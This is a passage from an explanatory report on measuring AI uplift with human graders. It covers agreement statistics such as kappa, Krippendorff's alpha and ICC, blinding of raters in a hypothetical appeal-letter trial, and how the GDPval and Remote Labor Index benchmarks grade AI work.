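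Ma and colleagues used weighted kappa for a five-level scale of how much of the work people kept for themselves, from full AI autonomy to full human involvement. The two researchers chose the same level for 10 of the 20 sessions and were one level apart on the other 10, so the average squared gap was 0.5. Weighted kappa was 0.65, so the average squared gap expected by chance must have been about 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 1.43.

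That second number depends on how varied the sessions were. If both researchers had spread their ratings evenly over all five levels, the expected gap would have been 4 and weighted kappa 0.88. If they had split them evenly between two neighbouring levels, the expected gap would have been 0.5 and weighted kappa zero. In all three cases, the researchers agree on half the sessions and differ by one level on the rest.

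A one-level disagreement can matter if the ratings are later used to sort people into groups. Ma and colleagues called people at level 3 or above "hands-on" and the rest "hands-off", so two raters who chose levels 2 and 3 would have put the same person in different groups. The researchers sensibly settled every disagreement by discussion before using the levels. The 0.65 is the agreement between their separate ratings, and nobody measured how reproducible the ratings reached by discussion would be.

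A study that reports weighted kappa should also name its weights. Linear weights penalize disagreements in proportion to the gap between ratings, while quadratic weights use the square of the gap. Linear weights usually give a lower figure when most disagreements are small. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compares AI judges with human raters of legal search results. It recommends AC2, Gwet's version of AC1 for ordered scales, over Krippendorff's alpha (explained below) when ratings are lopsided. For five of its six judges, however, the choice of weights made more difference than the choice of coefficient, because alpha fell between AC2 with linear weights and AC2 with quadratic weights. For the best judge, alpha was 0.70, while AC2 was 0.63 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights.

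### Three or more raters, and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa works only for pairs of raters. Fleiss' kappa extends chance correction to larger groups by asking how often two raters drawn from the group agree:

Fleiss' κ = (P − E) ÷ (1 − E).

P is the share of rater pairs that agree on a letter, averaged over all letters. E is the sum of the squares of each rating's share of the whole pool.

Suppose three advisers rate ten letters. All three advisers pass five letters, and all three fail two. Two advisers pass another two letters, and only one passes the last. Every pair of advisers agrees on the seven unanimous letters, and one pair in three agrees on each of the three split letters, so the observed agreement, P, is (7 + 3 × ⅓) ÷ 10 = 0.80. Of the 30 ratings, 20 are passes, so the agreement expected by chance, E, is (⅔)² + (⅓)² = 0.56. Fleiss' kappa is (P − E) ÷ (1 − E) = 0.24 ÷ 0.44, or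 about 0.55.

In its usual form, Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every letter and treats the ratings as unordered. Krippendorff's alpha drops both requirements. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De.

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between ratings in the whole pool, regardless of item. For categories, each disagreement counts as 1. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between the two scores, and for ranks, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two ranks.

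With only passes and fails and two raters, the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × s ÷ (number of passes × number of fails),

where n is the total number of ratings and s is the number of items on which the raters split. On the easy criterion that gives 1 − 199 × 10 ÷ (180 × 20) = 0.45, almost the same as kappa, so alpha has the prevalence problem too. Krippendorff's own smallest example is a good warning about percent agreement. Two observers agree on six items out of ten, which sounds better than nothing, but alpha is 0.095.

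Alpha accounts for missing ratings by giving each remaining rating the same total weight. A letter with three ratings contributes three pairs, each with half the weight of the single pair from a letter with two ratings. A letter that only one adviser rated is excluded because there is no second rating to compare. In a larger example, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5, and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

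A team has to decide which of these types of scale it is using before it looks at the results. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives a more extreme example. Five observers judged from newspaper articles how likely a political challenger was to win, on four levels from sure loser to likely winner. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Alpha was 0.76 when the levels were treated as ranks and 0.48 when they were treated as unordered categories.

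Hayes and Krippendorff want alpha to become the standard measure, partly because kappa can be higher when one rater is more lenient than the other. For example, two advisers might rate 100 letters, both passing 30, both failing 30 and disagreeing on 40. If each adviser passes 20 of the disputed letters, kappa is 0.20. If the first adviser passes all 40, kappa rises to 0.31, although the advisers agree no more often and now differ systematically in leniency. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases. The two coefficients will be close for most pairs of trained raters, and a large difference is a reason to check who is more lenient.

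### Why correlation is not agreement

People may be tempted to report a correlation when scores are numerical. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rank orders match. Either can be high even when the scores differ. Suppose one adviser gives five letters 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of 10, and a second always scores one point higher, giving 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both correlations equal 1, although the advisers never give a letter the same score.

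| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (evenly spaced scores) | 0.80 |

The correlation is perfect even though the advisers never give the same score. With a pass mark of 4, the first adviser passes two letters and the second passes three. Similarly, the scores from one of Pradhan and colleagues' AI judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the human raters' scores but matched them only 26% of the time, and kappa was 0.07.

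The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between letters. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, distinguish ten forms. The choice that most often changes the answer is between consistency and absolute agreement. For a single rater's scores,

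consistency ICC = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute-agreement ICC = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + (k ÷ n) × (MSC − MSE)),

where n is the number of letters and k the number of raters. The three MS terms are "mean squares" from a standard analysis of variance: MSR measures variation between letters, MSC variation between raters, and MSE whatever is left over.

In the example, MSR is 5 and MSC is 2.5. MSE is 0 because the one-point gap between the raters never varies. Consistency excludes a constant gap, so it is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. Absolute agreement includes the gap through an extra term in the denominator, (2 ÷ 5) × 2.5 = 1, so it is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

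Consistency is enough if the team only wants to rank the letters. It may also be enough if both advisers score every letter in both arms, because the extra point then cancels out when the team subtracts one arm's average from the other's. It is not enough if the charity cares how many letters reach a fixed pass mark, or if the lenient adviser scores more letters from one arm than from the other.

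Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both forms instead of choosing between them, along with an older one-way version that does not separate differences between raters from other error. If all three values nearly match, the raters have no important systematic difference. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, the raters differ systematically.

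Koo and Li's other choices concern how the ICC will be used. Researchers can treat their raters as a sample from a wider population of similar raters or as the only raters of interest, which changes the interpretation of the ICC but not its formula. The ICC for the average of several raters' scores is normally higher than the ICC for a single rater, so a study that will use single ratings should not report the ICC for the average.

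The ICC also depends heavily on how much the letters differ. If the first adviser had given scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the second had again scored each letter one point higher, the ICC for absolute agreement would be 0.95. The advisers would disagree by as much as before, but the disagreement would be small relative to the wider spread of scores. A low ICC can simply mean that the letters were all similar.

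### Checking for a systematic difference

The Bland–Altman check, named after the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, keeps the disagreement in the original units. For each letter, subtract one adviser's score from the other's. The average of these differences is the bias. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences if they are roughly bell-shaped, are

bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

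Suppose the second adviser's scores for ten letters exceed the first's by 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 points. The bias is 1 point and the standard deviation is 0.67, so the limits of agreement run from −0.3 to 2.3 points. The charity can then judge whether that much disagreement is tolerable on a ten-point scale, which it couldn't do from an ICC of 0.83 alone.

The check also includes a graph of the difference between each letter's two scores against their average. The graph can reveal opposite biases that cancel out in the overall average. If an adviser scores weak letters a point lower than a colleague does and strong letters a point higher, the average bias can be zero, but the dots on the graph will slope.

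*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026) reports nearly all of these statistics for one set of scores. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 students' answers to exam questions about computer commands, with each question worth 0.25 to 1.25 points.

| Statistic for the three instructors | Value | 95% interval |
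|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.949 | 0.942 to 0.955 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.943 | 0.934 to 0.950 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.949 | 0.941 to 0.955 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.948 | 0.948 to 0.954 |
| Average size of the difference | 0.028 points | |
| Bland–Altman bias | −0.008 points | −0.010 to −0.005 |

The correlation and the absolute-agreement ICC are almost identical, which rules out a large constant gap between instructors. The coefficients are probably high partly because many answers were easy to mark. On average, the instructors gave 350 answers zero marks and 557 answers full marks, together about three-quarters of the total.

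Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that there was no significant systematic bias. But their interval for the bias excludes zero, so it is statistically significant, though very small. The bias is also an average over three pairs of instructors, which hides that one instructor was more generous than the other two. That instructor gave an average final grade of 5.54 out of 10 and failed 39.1% of the students, while the others gave averages of 5.33 and 5.36 and failed 43.7% and 44.8%.

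So instructors with an ICC of 0.95 could still differ by about five percentage points in the share of students they failed, because many students were close to the pass mark. The appeal-letter charity is looking for a gain of ten points. If one such instructor marked most of one arm and a stricter colleague marked most of the other, the difference in strictness alone could add or remove half of that gain.

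The study uses a different form of ICC for the AI graders. The best AI grader had a consistency ICC of 0.888 with the instructors' consensus, which is not directly comparable to the instructors' absolute-agreement ICC of 0.949.

### Putting an interval on the figure

An agreement figure comes from a sample of letters, and a different sample would give a different figure. The bootstrap estimates how different. For the two advisers it works like this:

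1. Draw 100 letters at random from the 100 they rated, putting each one back before the next draw. Some letters will appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep both advisers' ratings of a letter together.
2. Calculate kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval.

One draw on the easy criterion might contain 88 letters that both advisers pass, 2 that both fail and 10 on which they disagree, giving a kappa of about 0.23. Another might contain 83, 8 and 9, giving 0.59. After thousands of draws, the interval for kappa is roughly 0.1 to 0.7 on the easy criterion and roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on the hard one. The interval for percent agreement is about 0.84 to 0.95 on both. The easy criterion's kappa of 0.44 is therefore very uncertain as well as low, because it depends so much on the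 five letters that both advisers failed.

Hayes and Krippendorff bootstrapped the newspaper ratings 10,000 times. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also used the bootstrap results to estimate the chance that reliability falls short of a chosen minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

Their method resamples pairs of ratings, whereas the steps above resample whole letters. Pairs from the same article are not independent, since a single odd rating affects every pair it belongs to, so intervals based on pairs may be too narrow. Similarly, if each volunteer wrote several letters, the team should resample volunteers and keep each volunteer's letters together. The exam answers were grouped in the same way, as the exam had 16 questions, and the published intervals would be too narrow if the calculation treated all 1,200 answers as independent.

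Formulas can replace the bootstrap in simple cases, but they need care. Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals. The weighted kappa interval in the exam study also looks odd, since its lower end equals the estimate.

Resampling letters does nothing about the choice of raters. With two advisers, no number of draws will reveal what a third would have said.

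### How high is high enough?

J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known labels for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them as slight agreement up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff's customary advice is stricter. He recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for the text-analysis program, also gives 0.90 as a possible minimum. For the ICC, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, up to 0.75 moderate, up to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent.

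Applied to the examples so far, the two best-known sets of thresholds give these verdicts:

| Ratings | Figure | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, easy criterion | 0.44 | Moderate | Too low |
| Letters, hard criterion | 0.80 | Substantial | Just reliable enough |
| Ma and colleagues' five-level scale | 0.65 | Substantial | Just too low |
| Newspaper articles, levels as ranks | 0.76 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
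| Newspaper articles, levels as categories | 0.48 | Moderate | Too low |

(Krippendorff's limits are meant for alpha, which for the letters is within 0.01 of kappa. Quadratic weighted kappa is usually close to alpha for evenly spaced scores.)

Ma and colleagues describe their 0.65 as substantial agreement. That is correct under one convention, but the ratings would be disqualified under the other, and the agreement would be moderate if Koo and Li's labels were applied. Twenty sessions are too few to show which label fits. Even the raw agreement of 50% has a 95% interval from about 30% to 70%. Koo and Li recommend judging an ICC by its interval for this reason, and the same practice would help with the other coefficients.

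Landis and Koch's labels don't transfer between coefficients. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), co-written by Gwet, applied them to AC1, and according to Vach and Gerke many researchers have done the same. By those labels, the two advisers who never failed the same letter have "substantial" agreement, with an AC1 of 0.76. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review that considers AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence an advantage, also rejects applying the labels to AC1.

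A bigger difficulty is that no threshold reflects what the scores are for. A kappa of 0.80 on the hard criterion means the advisers split on one letter in ten. That would be a lot if the charity used one adviser's rating to decide whether to send a particular family's letter. A trial with several hundred letters per arm, where the same advisers rate both arms without knowing which is which, can tolerate a good deal of random disagreement, because it mostly adds noise that a larger sample can reduce. A much smaller disagreement could ruin the trial if it always favoured fluent letters. The exam instructors would pass any threshold in use, even though one of them failed noticeably fewer students.

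A team trying to reach a fixed agreement target may also adopt a rule like the one requiring the words "counted twice", which raises agreement but causes good letters to fail.

A team can instead set its own minimum level of agreement by asking how much disagreement would change its decision. The charity could have two advisers rate a pilot batch from both arms, then calculate the uplift from each adviser's ratings separately. If one set of ratings gives an uplift of 12 points and the other gives 4, the ratings are not reliable enough to decide whether to buy the assistant, whatever the kappa. If they give 12 and 11, a kappa of 0.65 may be high enough.

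### Choosing a statistic

The choice depends mainly on the type of score and the number of raters.

| Data | Statistic | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, pass or fail | Cohen's kappa | All four counts, and percent agreement |
| Two raters, ordered levels | Weighted kappa, with the weights named | Exact agreement, and agreement within one level |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa | Percent agreement for each pair of raters |
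| Any number of raters, with gaps in the ratings | Krippendorff's alpha, with the type of scale named | The number of items with at least two ratings |
| Numerical scores with an absolute meaning | Absolute-agreement ICC | Bland–Altman bias and limits |
| Numerical scores used only for ranking | Consistency ICC | The absolute-agreement ICC, to reveal any constant gap |

Percent agreement belongs in every report because anyone can understand it, but it should not be the only statistic. AC1 is a reasonable addition when nearly all items fall into one category, as long as kappa or the counts are reported with it. A correlation adds little if the report already includes the ICC.

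These statistics mean little unless the raters worked separately, from the same instructions, on items typical of the whole study. Hayes and Krippendorff put these conditions before any choice of formula. In Ma and colleagues' study, an AI model proposed 160 scores for the finished analyses, and researchers who could see those scores left 145 unchanged. This 91% agreement is not comparable with agreement between two people who marked the work independently. Only one researcher checked each analysis, so the study has no figure for independent agreement on these grades.

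For the appeal letters, the registered plan could specify Cohen's kappa for the valid-ground rating, with a bootstrap interval that resamples volunteers. It should also include reporting the four counts separately for each arm, so readers can tell a change in the pass rate from a change in how well the advisers agree.

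## How can human scoring be made reliable and blind?

Before anyone calculates a kappa, the charity decides who scores the letters, how the scorers learn the rubric and what they know about each letter's origin. The agreement it reports will depend on these decisions. Suppose the trial has collected 770 letters, 385 from each arm, and scorers must judge whether each one gives a valid ground.

### Choosing the raters

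Raters need less expertise when the grading materials give them more help. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation grade the work, because there is no answer key and they have to weigh structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI on freelance projects such as floor plans and animations. Its graders were a mix of trained workers and subject experts, who could compare each piece of AI work with a professional's finished version. AI works alone in both benchmarks, so neither measures uplift, but they are among the largest recent examples of human grading.

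In the appeal-letter study, several groups could score something:

| Rater | Can judge | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits adviser | Whether the ground is valid | Whether a particular officer will act on it |
| Non-expert with a written key | Whether the letter names an error listed in the key | A valid ground that the key does not list |
| The family | Whether the facts about them are right | Whether the ground is valid |
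| The participant who wrote the letter | How tiring the work was; whether the assistant was easy to use | The quality of the letter, since the participant knows the arm and has a stake in the score |

Non-experts cost less than advisers, and the team can test whether they are accurate enough by having both groups score the same 100 pilot letters. Suppose the non-experts match the advisers on 47 of the 50 unaided letters but only 38 of the 50 AI-assisted ones. Suppose also that the mismatches on AI-assisted letters usually occur because the non-experts pass a fluent letter that gives no ground. Overall agreement is 85%, but using these raters would inflate the measured uplift. The non-experts could still check the reference numbers.

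### Writing the rubric and training the raters

Kelly and colleagues ask teams to pilot their scoring criteria on sample work and check the rubric against expert judgment. The sample should include letters from both arms, because AI-assisted letters may fail in ways the rubric's author didn't anticipate. One pilot letter might point out the duplicated March pay but also cite a housing rule that doesn't exist. The advisers need to decide whether such a letter passes before they score the full set.

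Adding detail to a rubric doesn't always help. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to one overall judgment with a written justification. This method suits a logo better than an appeal letter. The valid ground for an appeal is specific enough to write into a rubric, and polish would be more likely to sway the adviser if the score were based on an overall impression.

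Raters then practise on shared examples. Mazeika and colleagues gave theirs videos and documents that explained the procedure and common mistakes. Raters had to judge as a reasonable client would, rather than by their own taste, and forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the professional's version had similar ones. The researchers revised the instructions and audited the raters until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects.

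That target was easier to reach than it sounds because almost all the AI work was unacceptable at the time, so chance agreement was high. A better practice set for the advisers would contain about as many good letters as bad ones, plus several borderline ones, and the team would check each adviser's passes and fails separately.

The training also covered typical AI failures, such as nonsensical text inside images. This is sensible when raters know they are judging AI work, but in a two-arm trial it could teach advisers to recognize AI-assisted letters and look harder for faults in them. The appeal-letter training should use faults from both arms, without labeling which arm each came from.

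### Scoring, overlap and drift

Each adviser scores alone. With four advisers, the team could give each a random share of the letters from each arm, so that one lenient adviser doesn't score mostly AI-assisted letters. A second adviser also scores a random 20% of the letters, or 154. The advisers don't know which letters are scored twice, because they might take more care over those letters, and the agreement figure would overstate how well they agree on the other 616.

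Standards can drift over weeks of scoring. An adviser who has read 150 vague complaints may start to pass any letter that mentions March. To detect this, the team can mix the same 20 pilot letters into each adviser's pile at the start, middle and end. If an adviser passes 10 of them in the first week and 14 in the fourth, the team should check which verdicts changed, review the rubric and have someone rescore the recent letters. Advisers may recognize repeated letters, so it helps to have several sets of similar difficulty.

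The harm from drift depends on the order of scoring. Suppose the advisers' pass rate rises by eight percentage points between the first and second halves of the work, with no change in the letters. If they score all the unaided letters first, the drift adds eight points to the measured uplift. If they score letters from both arms in random order, the drift raises both pass rates by about the same amount and largely cancels out.

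When two advisers disagree on an overlap letter, a third can score it without seeing their verdicts, or the two can discuss it. The team should keep the original verdicts and calculate agreement from those. It also needs a rule for disagreements that neither method resolves. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, recorded a tie when three raters gave three different answers about which of two AI deliverables was better.

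The write-up should report the advisers' qualifications and training, the rubric, the size of the overlap, the agreement in each arm before discussion, and the results of the drift checks.

### Hiding the arm

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which arm a piece of work came from. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing metadata, randomizing the order of the work and using graders who have no other part in the study. A letter's file name, upload folder or editing history can reveal its arm. For example, the history of a letter pasted in whole may show two minutes of editing. The team can avoid this by copying the text of every letter into the same plain template and giving each letter a random number. Someone who doesn't score letters keeps the list that links numbers to arms.

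An adviser who supervised the writing sessions may recognise a participant's letter even if it is identified only by a number. Advisers should therefore not recruit participants, answer their questions or help with the analysis. The analyst can also be blind, by working with arms labelled A and B until the main calculation is finished. Participants can't be blind because they know whether they have an assistant. Kelly and colleagues want reports to state whether participants, researchers, graders and analysts were each blind, and where blinding was impossible.

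Graders can sometimes recognize a model by its writing even when its name has been removed. Patwardhan and colleagues gave graders unlabelled work and removed model names from the filenames, but they left the style and content of the work unchanged. They acknowledge that experts may still have recognized the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

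An appeal letter could contain a similar slip, such as the line "Here is a polished version of your letter." Removing the line helps keep the advisers blind but also hides a mistake that the housing office would see. Someone who isn't scoring can count such lines in both arms and delete them before the advisers read the letters, and the team can report the count as a secondary outcome.

### When style gives the arm away

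The team can find out whether advisers recognize AI-assisted letters by asking them. After all the scoring is finished, it gives the advisers a random 200 letters, 100 from each arm, and asks them to guess the arm of each and give a reason. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues while they score. Pure guessing would get about 100 right and would rarely fall outside the range from 86 to 114. If the advisers get 130 right, the blinding has partly failed. (The range is approximate, because guesses by the same adviser are not independent.)

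Correct guesses don't prove that the scores are biased. If AI helps people find the duplicated payslip, advisers may guess "AI" because the letter is good. Their reasons help show whether they guessed from quality or style. "It spotted the March error" is a judgment of quality, while "it has three tidy headings" is a clue from style.

A small experiment can measure the bias more directly. The team takes pilot letters that aren't in the trial and labels each one "written with AI" for two of the four advisers and "written without AI" for the other two, regardless of how it was written. Suppose the advisers pass 44% of letters with the AI label and 56% with the other. Because the letters are the same, the 12-point gap comes from the label or from chance. An explicit label probably affects advisers more than a suspicion does, so the bias in the real scores may be smaller. But 12 points is more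 than the ten-point gain the charity is looking for. Since the experiment deceives the advisers, it needs ethics approval and an explanation afterwards, which Kelly and colleagues require for any deception.

If advisers can guess the arm and the label affects their scores, the team has several ways to reduce the damage, and most work best when it plans them before the trial:

- Give participants in both arms the same letter template, with fixed headings and a word limit. Fewer differences in style then arise in the first place.
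- Standardize punctuation and layout in both arms, but leave the words alone.
- Make the criterion more factual. "Does the letter identify an error that the payslips confirm?" leaves less room for prejudice than "Is this a strong appeal?"
- Have an assistant with no other role copy out only the sentences that state a ground, and let the advisers score those. This can't be used to score clarity, and the team has to check the copying.

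Rewriting every letter with the same language model would hide style more thoroughly, but the model might also repair a muddled argument or drop the crucial detail, in which case the advisers would be scoring the model's work instead of the participants'.

If none of this works, the report should describe the scoring as unblinded and compare the likely bias with the result. A 12-point bias against unaided letters could explain almost all of a measured uplift of 14 points, but less than half of an uplift of 30.

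### How many raters per letter?

The Spearman–Brown formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, predicts how much reliability improves when a study averages the scores of several raters:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater's scores, k is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average. If one adviser's reliability is 0.50, the average of three has a reliability of

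3 × 0.50 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

A reliability of 0.50 means that half the variation in scores comes from differences between letters and half from the rater's errors. Averaging three raters keeps the variation between letters and cuts the variation from error to a third, which gives 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.167) = 0.75. This exceeds the minimum intraclass correlation of 0.70 that Kelly and colleagues suggest. Two raters would reach only 0.67. The gain from each additional rater shrinks quickly, and a tenth raises reliability by less than 0.01.

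Single-rater reliability can be near 0.50 even among specialists. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI researchers and engineers rated work tasks, with at least two experts rating each task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for how well current AI could automate a task and 0.51 for how much human involvement it would need. If these figures are treated as the reliability of one expert, averaging two experts' ratings would raise reliability to about 0.70 and 0.68, respectively.

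The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If the raters share a preference for fluent prose, r and the predicted R both rise, but the scores are no more accurate.

To measure uplift, the team also has to decide whether to pay for more ratings of each letter or for more letters. If letters cost nothing, it should collect more of them. With 600 ratings available in an arm and r = 0.50, scoring 600 letters once gives an average with half the variance of scoring 200 letters three times. But each new letter in the trial needs another participant. Suppose recruiting and paying a participant costs $80, a rating costs $20 and the team has $42,000 for each arm:

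| Advisers per letter | Letters per arm | Reliability of the average | Standard error of the arm's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 0.50 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 350 | 0.67 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.047 |

(The standard error is in standard deviations of a single adviser's scores.) Two advisers per letter give the most precise estimate, though the differences are small. In general, the best number of raters is about

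√[(cost of a letter ÷ cost of a rating) × (1 − r) ÷ r],

which here is √(4 × 1) = 2. If single advisers had a reliability of 0.80, the answer would be one. The calculation applies to an average over many letters. If the charity wants to know whether a particular family's letter is ready to send, extra letters from other people are no help, and three advisers are better than two.

### Scores, comparisons and a client's decision

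So far the advisers have judged each letter by itself, which is called absolute scoring. This gives the charity the number it needs, the share of letters with a valid ground, but the results can be distorted if advisers' standards drift over time or if some advisers are stricter than others.

In a pairwise comparison, an adviser reads one letter from each arm and chooses the better one. A lenient adviser and a strict one can easily make the same choice, and small differences in quality show up even when nearly all the letters would pass or nearly all would fail. But if advisers prefer the AI-assisted letter 60% of the time, the charity still doesn't know whether either letter gives a valid ground. Putting the letters side by side also makes differences in style more obvious, which makes blinding harder.

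In an accept-or-reject decision, the scorer judges whether the person who needs the work would use it. A single serious fault can outweigh many strengths. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of Mazeika's co-authors, says of an attractive window design that "if the dimensions are incorrect, it doesn’t matter how pleasing it looks." The drawback is that a nearly finished job counts the same as an empty file. Clients also differ in what they will accept, and even software maintainers are inconsistent about human-written code, so one client's decision is weak evidence.

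The choice of scoring format can change the impression a study gives, because a model can earn about two-thirds of the points on a rubric and still produce work that the person who asked for it would not accept. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff regularly do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

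### How GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grade work

The two benchmarks use different formats for their main results:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work graded | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Question | Is the AI's work better than the professional's, worse or as good? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's? |
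| Raters | Three experts in the occupation for each piece of AI work | Three trained raters, with a majority vote |
| Blinding | Work unlabelled, but style may reveal the source | None: raters know which work is the professional's |
| Average time per judgment | More than an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Agreement between raters | 71% | 94.4% |

Grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at an hour each.

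The 71% agreement reported by Patwardhan and colleagues includes half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the gap between two graders' verdicts. Weighted kappa and the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered verdicts like these, although Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha "less directly applicable" because the verdicts are ordered. If AI and professionals each won half the time, with no ties, chance agreement would be 50% and agreement corrected for chance would be (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.42.

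A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether the losing work was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where it had lost to the professional's. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better, and about 29% called it bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. An accept-or-reject question would have shown that a large share of the losing work was usable.

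Raters appear to agree much more often in the Remote Labor Index, but the prevalence problem makes its 94.4% agreement hard to interpret. The best AI agent in the original study had 2.5% of its projects accepted. Two raters who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them (0.025² + 0.975²). The raters may have accepted more than 2.5% before the researchers checked their verdicts, which would lower chance agreement. Mazeika and colleagues also had raters compare pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one or calling them equal. The raters agreed on only 56.9% of these comparisons, but chance agreement would be 33%.

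The researchers' own audit is better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that the raters had accepted, which was feasible because there were few. Two researchers also checked comparisons from 50 random projects and found no good work that the raters had wrongly rejected. With only 50 checks, however, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%. Correcting errors at that rate could have raised the best score from 2.5% to about 8%.

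The original 94.4% agreement figure may no longer apply because scores have risen so much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page for a model released in November 2026, lists scores of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If raters accept 41.3% of projects, they would agree by chance only about 52% of the time, so a new agreement figure would be far more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still quoted 94.4% when the top score had reached 15.8%. A full audit would now cover about 100 accepted projects for the best model instead of six.

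Better AI work also takes longer to judge. In an example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A rater could discover this only by opening the model. The original raters had up to 20 minutes per project and could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, which worked well when most flaws were obvious.

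Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

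## Does work that passes automated tests meet the standard of the people who use it?

Grading one model on GDPval takes 2,000 hours of expert time, which few teams have, so many rely on automated tests instead. Software is a good place to find out what such tests miss, since many projects have both maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and a large set of tests.

### How a unit-test scorer works

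A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a housing office uses a function that adds up a family's income. A test could give it payslips for 900 and 1,100 and check that it returns 2,000.

SWE-bench Verified scores each repair with two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the faulty code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes before the repair and should still pass afterwards, to check that the repair broke nothing else. The model sees the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests. Its repair has to pass every test.

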